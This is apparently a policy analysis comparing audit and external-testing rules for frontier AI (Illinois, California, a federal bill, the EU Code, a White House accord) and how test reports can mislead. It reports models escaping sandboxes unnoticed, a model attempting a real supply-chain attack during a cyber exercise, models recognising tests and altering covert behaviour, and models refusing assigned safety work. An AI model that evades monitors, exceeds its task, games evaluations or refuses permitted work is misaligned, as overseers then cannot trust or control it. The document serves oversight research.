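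The federal bill would also make the framework more demanding. In Illinois, a developer decides most of its own rules, as long as it covers the required subjects. Under the federal bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. These minimums would make a compliance audit more valuable, because a company could not make its commitments as weak as it likes.

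Federal officials would also see more, because a developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million each, so a company that published its audit report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

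### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

The second check would require a very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the earlier example, where the committee read the laboratory's warning and released the model anyway, an IVO would have to look beyond the committee's minutes and decide whether safeguards that fail in an afternoon are good enough.

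Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO values a model's expected benefits at $20 billion a year and estimates a 1% annual chance that the model will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails.

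Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance for events like these. The bill does not specify how to value deaths or whether a company's profits count as benefits. Under the definition, a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that most people would find alarming, because the bill sets no upper limit on risk. The Under Secretary could narrow these gaps by regulation and would have to set minimum requirements for assessments.

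Applicants for a licence would have to submit a plan describing their benchmarks, methods and staff, how they would keep up with the technology, and how they would prescribe corrective action and check that a developer had carried it out. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. That independence may be hard to maintain, because the developer would hire the IVO, and an IVO's main clients would be a handful of AI companies. Apparently to address this, the bill would require IVOs to report their sources of funding. It would also require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report each year on the market for IVOs and any threats to their independence.

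Like the Illinois Act, the bill does not explicitly require the assessor to test a model. But the licence application must include benchmarks and technologies, and the developer must give the IVO timely access to its systems, staff and unredacted records. It would be hard to judge a safeguard against misuse without attacking it or examining the results of someone else's attack. If a developer materially restricts what the IVO can see, the report must describe the restriction. A reader would then know, for instance, if the assessor never had access to the version of the model without safeguards, a fact that SB 53 lets a developer leave out.

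The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not stop the final version from reaching the government, whereas OpenAI could have blocked parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill does not expressly prevent an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the developer could still apply informal pressure.

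If the IVO submitted a report on March 1 recommending corrections, the developer would have until March 15 to describe what it had done or would do about them. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were adequate. By March 31 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. If officials thought the redactions went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review them.

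Models can change within six months, so the bill also provides for reports between the regular ones. An IVO that decides an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid would have to say so within seven days. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

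Outside an emergency, a negative verdict has limited force. The bill would fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or failing to submit or publish the required documents, but it does not itself make rejecting the IVO's recommendations an offence. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the scheme's strength depends heavily on those rules. A developer would also face some pressure from having to publish a report in which the IVO found its safeguards inadequate.

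The IVO would have more to fear from a mistaken approval than an Illinois auditor would. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the developer had failed to act. Other grounds for losing a licence are:

- a materially misleading plan, or serious failure to follow it
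- a change that compromises the IVO's independence from the AI industry
- methods that advances in technology have made obsolete
- failure to meet the IVO's other duties under the bill

The risk of losing their licence should discourage IVOs from writing lenient reports, but it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable deficiency. Developers would then have to pick out the serious warnings from the defensive ones. But developers also choose their own IVOs, which favours assessors with a reputation for being easy to satisfy.

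A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to attract firms to the role, because no small firm could insure itself against a catastrophe. But the main check on an IVO would then be the threat of losing its licence, and revoking a licence might leave developers with nobody to hire.

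The supply of assessors also determines when the duty begins. Very large developers would have a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on a client. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never start. The compliance audit, by contrast, would be due a year after enactment regardless. California's abandoned audit clause also had a fixed start date.

The bill, H.R. 9925, has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It also went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Later that month, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends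 in early January 2027.

The bill would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Illinois's audit requirement would probably be overridden too. Large developers would then face stricter rules in most respects, but the public would lose Illinois's check on the accuracy of transparency reports.

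### Outside tests under the European code

The European Union instead has outsiders test the model. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models. A signatory must test such a model itself and also have independent external evaluators test it. The evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security, and the signatory must give them enough access, information and time.

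A signatory may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already been assessed. This saves effort on minor updates, but the company itself initially makes the comparison. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that finds no evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

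The exception for a failed search resembles the delay built into the FRONTIER Act because both prevent a shortage of assessors from halting the industry. Under the federal bill, there would be no adequacy assessment until an IVO was available. A European signatory, however, has to look for an evaluator each time and justify going without one, which at least leaves a record of the shortage.

The results go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories send it a confidential report on each model, with any available reports from the external evaluators or a justification for their absence. They publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore know a great deal about an outside test that the public has never heard of. In California, by contrast, the state sees the same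 brief summary as the public.

An evaluator working under the Code would learn things that an Illinois auditor might miss, such as whether a model can help a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. But the evaluator might not learn whether the company skipped a promised test of an earlier model or overruled its safety staff. The AI Office has to find such problems in the company's own reports or by using its powers under the AI Act, which include fines. The Code is not law, so the fines are for breaking the Act. They can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

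### The White House accord

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" has the nearest deadline of these arrangements and is the hardest to classify. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

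In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". As Duball noted, the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump told reporters that the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to get into them.

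The auditor assesses whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended" (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). This could be technically demanding. For example, an auditor might plant simulated escape attempts in a company's logs and count how many its monitoring software caught. Neither the Illinois Act nor the compliance half of the federal bill expressly requires such a test.

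But "as intended" lets the company decide what the system is for. If it designed a monitor to catch half of all escape attempts and the monitor does so, the system is operating as intended, even though half the attempts succeed. An IVO would have to ask whether 50% was enough. According to Singh, the accord also uses the phrase "auditor or evaluator", which gives the companies some freedom over whom they hire and for what kind of work.

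The original document had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team, and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

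None of these dates is a deadline for the auditor to start or finish the audit. A company could fully keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, and the board committee could then review compliance in January without any findings from outside.

Another difficulty is that the deadlines put the auditor's hiring up to a month before the standards it would audit against. An auditor hired early can point out that a proposed standard is too vague to check, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The companies also had only four weeks between the White House's announcement on December 3 and the hiring deadline, which favours firms they already know. Anthropic, for example, already works with METR and Accenture.

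According to the published accounts, the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four points requires a company to publish the findings. The public may therefore learn that an audit exists without learning its scope or result. SB 53 would require a developer to mention the auditor in a transparency report only if the auditor's work was part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks from a released model.

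The accord would not satisfy the Illinois Act either, because it is a single unenforceable page with no reporting rules. A company can follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the Act only if state officials designate it, and they may do so only if it includes equivalent rules on incident reporting and requires equivalent audits.

The promise could still be useful. The promised auditors would start a year before Illinois requires any, and would give several firms experience in work that few have done. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A company that advertised its external auditor but gave it no work might also be sued for misleading the public, under the kind of consumer protection law California has used against OpenAI.

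### The duties compared

The table compares these arrangements with SB 53. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its compliance audit and adequacy assessment differ in almost every column.

| Duty | What outsiders examine | Standard | Access | Who pays | Who reads the result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing required; the developer states the extent of any outside involvement | None for outside tests | Developer decides | Not specified | Public, in the developer's summary | Up to $1 million for a missing or misleading report |
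| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules | The Act and the developer's own framework | Necessary materials, unredacted; limits on copying allowed | Developer; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer in full; public and state with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first breach, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Compliance with the framework | Developer's framework, above a federal minimum | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer; fee cannot depend on the result | Public with redactions; Commerce Department in full | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
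| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment (bill) | Framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Records, staff and systems; report must state any material limits | Developer, by implication | Commerce Department and developer together; public with redactions | Daily fines for obstructing the process; emergency order if risk is imminent; IVO can lose its licence |
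| EU Code of Practice | The model's capabilities and behaviour | The signatory's criteria for acceptable risk | Adequate access, information and time | Not specified | AI Office in confidence; public summary where needed | None under the Code; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| White House accord | Whether control and monitoring systems work as intended | The company's own standards, due January 31, 2027 | Not specified | Company, by implication | Committee of the company's board | No enforcement mechanism |

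## What a reported outside test shows about a model

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in 45% of its attempts, Claude Mythos 5.2 had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, without setting off an alarm. The figure for earlier models was under 15%. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes test conditions that make the meaning of the 45% figure narrower than it first seems.

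The institute had asked the model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, to escape from the weakest of its simulated sandboxes. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

The higher percentage shows what the model can do when it attempts the task, and the lower one shows how often this version did it on request. Neither shows how often the released product would escape in ordinary use. If a transparency report gave either number without the test conditions, readers would have to guess what it meant.

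### The conditions of a test

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so readers need to know which version the testers had. METR based its observations on Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and dated them September 23, but the observations were published on November 9, almost seven weeks later. If the model improved in between, the findings understate what it can do.

They also need to know whether the safeguards were on. A test with safeguards shows what the product will do for an ordinary user, while a test without them shows what someone could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. The two results can differ widely, and a low score from a safeguarded model might only mean that it declined to answer. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological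 threats.

Time matters most in tests of a model's safeguards. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. If they had stopped after an hour, they might have broken the older model's safeguards but wrongly reported that the newer model was secure.

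Testers' access to a model determines what they can notice. For example, seeing the model's raw reasoning helps a tester tell an honest solution from a trick. A tester with only the ordinary chat window sees just the final answer, and may mistake a copied solution for real ability or a deliberate error for a lack of ability.

Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out a model's full ability. It includes writing good prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and allowing repeated attempts. A model that fails a laboratory question in a single reply might solve it with a search engine and fifty tries. A criminal with a month to work would make those tries, so a test with little elicitation is weak evidence of what that person could achieve.

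A score also needs a threshold. Anthropic gave one in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, reporting that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development over a sustained period. Readers who think doubling is too high a threshold can at least argue about it. If a developer reports only that a model "performed moderately" on a biology test, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to a level that would have worried the developer.

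Gaps in testing are the hardest thing to find in a report. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and without such a list readers cannot see what is missing. Coverage can also change from one release to the next. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 included UK AISI's tests of the model on simulated computer networks. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, a first for an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, so its findings could not replace an outside test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

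### Why danger is easier to show than its absence

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and disabled the cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the incident the institute later investigated, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on.

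Those nine runs show that the model can behave this way and sometimes will. Because the safeguards were off, they do not show how often the general-release version would do the same. But later runs without the behaviour, however many, could not show that it never happened.

Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the runs were independent. That would be an alarming rate for a model that people use millions of times a day. Shorter tests show even less. At the roughly 21% rate the institute observed, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen nothing wrong 31% of the time.

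More runs reduce the role of luck, but they don't make up for a weak test. A clean result can also come from poor elicitation or from a model that refuses to take part. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the work. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so the clean result rests on fewer real trials than the total number run.

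### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly detect that a task looks like a test. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the monitoring work that produced this figure.

In 96% of runs, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. This figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, whether the thought changed what it did, or how often it has the same thought while doing real work. If it wondered about tests just as often with ordinary customers, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real work, and its good behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

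Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes how Anthropic reviewed transcripts of automated tests using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless.

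As Cheema points out, the card still offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its choices. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, which would make a clean result look better than it should. It might instead treat the test as a game and become reckless, which would not have that effect.

An experiment from 2025 gives some idea of how much a model's awareness of being tested can affect the results. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes how researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models during tests for covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so a reader who saw only the ordinary result would have underestimated the problem by almost half. When they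 inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These models are now old, and the effect could be larger or smaller in Mythos 5.2.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a much weaker reason to discount a bad result. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real.

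Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic. UK AISI used Petri, an open-source testing framework, to build a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. But even realistic tests leave some doubt about whether models recognise them. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says that one limit of its own assessment is that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

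A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge. A model cannot pass a hard chemistry exam just by recognising that it is an exam, although it could fail on purpose. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore still informative, but a spotless record on a test of honesty is hard to interpret without information about whether the model recognised the test.

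### STREAM

Two proposed standards would put most of these conditions into the published report. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and tasks) that measure chemical and biological abilities. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write it, and the team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

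| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; which results would rule the ability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring method; how the marking criteria came about, with quality checks; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an automated grader, the model behind it, its process and any comparison with other graders |
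| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test, and any adjustments for them; techniques for bringing out the ability |
| Model performance (3) | Representative scores, such as the mean or maximum; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison, who took part, their scores and any differences from the AI's test, and how testers got their best performance; otherwise, why there was no human comparison, and an alternative to it |
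| Interpretation (5) | Overall conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have disproved it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

A single test does not normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, and the criteria for baselines are split the same way. A test with one kind of grader would have to meet 22 or 23. A reviewer gives the report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

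The criterion about ruling an ability in or out addresses the difficulty of showing that a danger is absent. In one of the standard's sample answers, a developer uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science students score 60%. The test is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. A low score is more informative than a high one here, the reverse of the usual case, because the developer chose an easy test and set the threshold before running it. A low score would not rule out the skill, however, if the model deliberately underperformed.

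STREAM also addresses the concern that published details could help malicious actors. A developer can withhold a dangerous detail without losing credit if it shows that detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues judge only whether a report gives readers enough information to find the test's flaws, so a full score would not mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. The information must all be in one document, and a link to a fuller report elsewhere gets no points. The criteria also leave out the tester's relationship with the developer, so a report could get a full score without disclosing who chose the testers or paid them.

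### Audit Cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus on that relationship and the other circumstances of a test. Their standard, which applies to any kind of evaluation, sets out three principles that should run through the whole report and six subjects it should cover. They drew these from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. Each report received a score for each of the nine parts, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

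| Part | What the report should state | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Reasons for the choice of methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What the testers took for granted, for example about how the test relates to real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who tested | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they tested | Version, components, goal and type of test; when to repeat it and when the results expire | 1.25 |
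| How they tested | Procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Level of access, safeguards, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Selection of the testers, payment, conflicts of interest and contract terms | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, contact details, corrections, a plain summary and definitions | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on access and integrity. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information about the testers' access and resources, only 3 gave any about integrity, and none earned the top score on either. The 3 that covered integrity mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the testers. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo or UK AISI scored zero on integrity.

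Legislators cut SB 53's July requirements on access, independence and restrictions. Judging by these results, those requirements covered the facts that companies and testers were least likely to publish voluntarily.

Other rules had the same gap. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance documents, including laws, international statements and company policies. Eight called for information about integrity, and two called for information about access and resources.

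Practice has since improved in at least one case. METR now opens its summaries for Anthropic with a note on independence, disclosing that the agreement was unpaid and describing the editing arrangement. But none of the 20 reports stated when its results would expire, which matters because results can be superseded before they are published. When METR's September observations on Mythos 5.2 appeared, METR had already published a later assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment.

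Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that Audit Cards cannot guarantee that a disclosure is true. Filling one in also takes time from testers who may have only a few days. The details about access and integrity seem quick to report, since the dates, the type of access, the payment and the right to edit would fit in a short paragraph.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards

METR has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so comparing how the two companies present its work largely removes differences between testers. The points to compare are the conditions listed above: model version, safeguards, time, access, elicitation, the result that would have counted as dangerous, and what remained untested.

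Anthropic's system cards describe METR's work in more detail for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, METR says how long it tested the model and that it had access through the programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible. It also lists its tasks, which were Sunlight, a measure of open-ended research and report writing, a restricted version of a public contest in AI research and development, and a test of conceptual reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, METR identifies the snapshot and the date, and says it thought full automation of AI research unlikely but was uncertain. These details give readers a fair idea of how much the testing could have found.

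In the executive summaries, however, none of the three sentences about outside testing meets any item on the checklist. The June summary for Mythos 5 had nearly the same sentence about METR as the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The late-September summary for Opus 5.5 kept the claim of consistency but dropped the tester's name.

"Consistent" is also a weak word for a test result, because a short test that had little chance of finding a problem will be consistent with almost any reassuring conclusion. In the Opus 5.5 card, part of that conclusion concerns the pace of Anthropic's own development, which an outsider cannot measure directly by giving a model tasks. The statement may therefore add little even if it is accurate.

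OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives the raw counts for UK AISI's network test, so readers can do their own calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and its predecessor in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally able, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result suggests real progress but doesn't show how much.

Readers can't make such a check from the paragraph on METR's test without the time horizon estimates, though the paragraph does mention METR's doubts, which is more than Anthropic's executive summaries do. Readers have to look in METR's full report for the model versions and the access to raw reasoning. That linked material would not count under STREAM, which requires everything to be in one document.

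Anthropic's longer passages on METR's work are more useful to readers than OpenAI's paragraph, provided they read past the executive summary. OpenAI does better where it publishes an outside tester's raw counts. California's "extent" clause does not clearly require either practice.

Documents from one company can differ widely. Staufer and colleagues scored four papers and model cards that Google DeepMind released in 2024, and the average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. The 1.44 was the highest in the whole survey, and that document came out in the same month as the lowest-scoring of the four.

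### What developers commit to in advance

A test is easier to interpret if the developer has already published what the test will measure and which result would make the developer act. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked how far twelve companies had done this. They rated each company's frontier AI framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

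Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but promises little would score lower than one that promises a lot and does nothing. The raters also looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. They accept that low scores may be natural because the field is much younger than the industries the criteria came from.

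Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. When a framework does not define the limit, the developer can decide which test scores are worrying after seeing them, and neither a reader nor an outside tester can show that the developer has changed its standard. A compliance auditor in Illinois would face the same difficulty.

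Some of these frameworks have changed since the rating. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The raters also found that much better frameworks were already feasible. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes audits, board oversight and transparency. The best existing practices in that area would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

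## How selective testing and reporting change what a reader can infer

Reporting standards such as STREAM help readers judge a test that a developer has published. They help less if the developer commissioned other tests and didn't disclose them, or picked a tester likely to be lenient. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much these choices can weaken the evidence from a test that found no problems.

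### An invented example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. A reader who knows nothing else about a model should put its chance of being dangerous at 20%. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models, but also 10% of the safe ones.

Suppose the developer runs the test once and is certain to publish the result, good or bad. The test misses 20% of dangerous models, so 40 of the 200 get a clean result, along with 720 of the 800 safe models. Of the 760 models with a clean result, 40 are dangerous, so a reader who sees a clean result should lower the chance of danger to 40 ÷ 760, or about 5.3%.

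Now suppose the developer runs three independent tests and publishes a single clean result if it has one. All three tests flag a dangerous model 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the other 48.8% of dangerous models, or about 98, get at least one clean result. About 799 of the safe models do too, because all three tests give a false alarm only once in a thousand times. The chance that a model with a published clean result is dangerous is therefore 98 ÷ 897, or about 10.9%.

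If the developer had to publish all three results and all were clean, the reader could be far more confident that the model is safe. Only 0.8% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) pass all three tests, an average of 1.6 models, compared with 72.9% of safe ones, or about 583. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.3%.

Finally, suppose a single tester has a 50% chance of reporting "clean" regardless of what the test finds. Half of the dangerous models pass automatically, and the test misses 20% of the other half, so 120 dangerous models get clean reports. By the same reasoning, 760 safe models get clean reports. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is therefore 120 ÷ 880, or about 13.6%.

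| What happens | Dangerous models with this outcome | Safe models with this outcome | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, which the developer always publishes, is clean | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Developer runs three tests and shows one clean result | 98 | 799 | 10.9% |
| Developer must publish three tests, and all are clean | 1.6 | 583 | 0.3% |
| A tester with a 50% chance of saying "clean" regardless says "clean" | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |

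In three of the four rows, the public sees the same thing, one clean result. A reader who assumes it came from the only test, run by an honest tester, will estimate the risk at 5.3% when it may be more than twice that.

The 10.9% is also an average of three very different cases. If the two unpublished results were clean too, the chance of danger is 0.3%. If one of them was an alarm, it is 9%, and if both were, it is 78%. The developer knows which case applies. The problem gets worse with more tests. If a developer ran ten and showed only one clean result, the reader's estimate would be about 18%, barely below the starting point.

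The very low figure for three clean results depends on the tests being independent. If all three testers used the same weak method, or the model behaved well because it recognised every test, a reader might learn little more from three clean results than from one.

An alarm from a lenient tester, however, should count as much as one from a tester who is always honest. In the example, the lenient tester raises an alarm only when reporting the test honestly, so an alarm puts the chance of danger at 67% in both cases. But if the developer knows in advance which testers will say "clean" regardless of the result and hires one of them, the clean report provides no information and the chance of danger stays at 20%.

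Bond markets provide evidence that companies do select their assessors this way. A company that sells a bond usually pays credit rating agencies to grade it. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings* (2019) estimates how generously each agency tends to rate a given firm compared with other agencies. New bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies biased in the firm's favour, and the pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating. It was also stronger for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. This is discouraging for frontier AI, where many models have few outside testers and there is no agreed way to measure the risk.

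### Why silence should look bad

Readers can also learn from what a developer leaves out. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers who are suspicious of a seller's silence can force the seller to reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number of apples but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

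*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates this process, which economists call unravelling, with student grades. Students have grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only those above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average of all the silent students, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. The process repeats down to the lowest grades.

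Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of evidence but cannot misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume the worst about it, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

If this reasoning held for AI, a ban on lying might be enough and a disclosure law would add little. But it rests on several assumptions:

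- The seller cannot lie.
- Buyers can check a claim at no cost.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers are rational and draw the harshest conclusion consistent with what they hear.

California's ban on misleading statements partly meets the requirement that disclosures be honest, but the requirement that readers can check them is harder to meet. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. The number of testing days is verifiable, like the diamond's weight, but a claim of "rigorous external testing" is closer to the promise of happiness. For qualities that buyers can't check, Grossman suggests a warranty, since a seller who refuses to guarantee a product against breakdown reveals doubts about it. But no AI company could credibly guarantee full compensation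 for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

Disclosure can also do harm, for example by revealing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. As Smith explains, a firm will then disclose only if the gain over silence exceeds the harm. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the harm is equivalent to 0.1 in quality, every firm below 0.2 stays silent. A developer can therefore have an honest reason to withhold a result.

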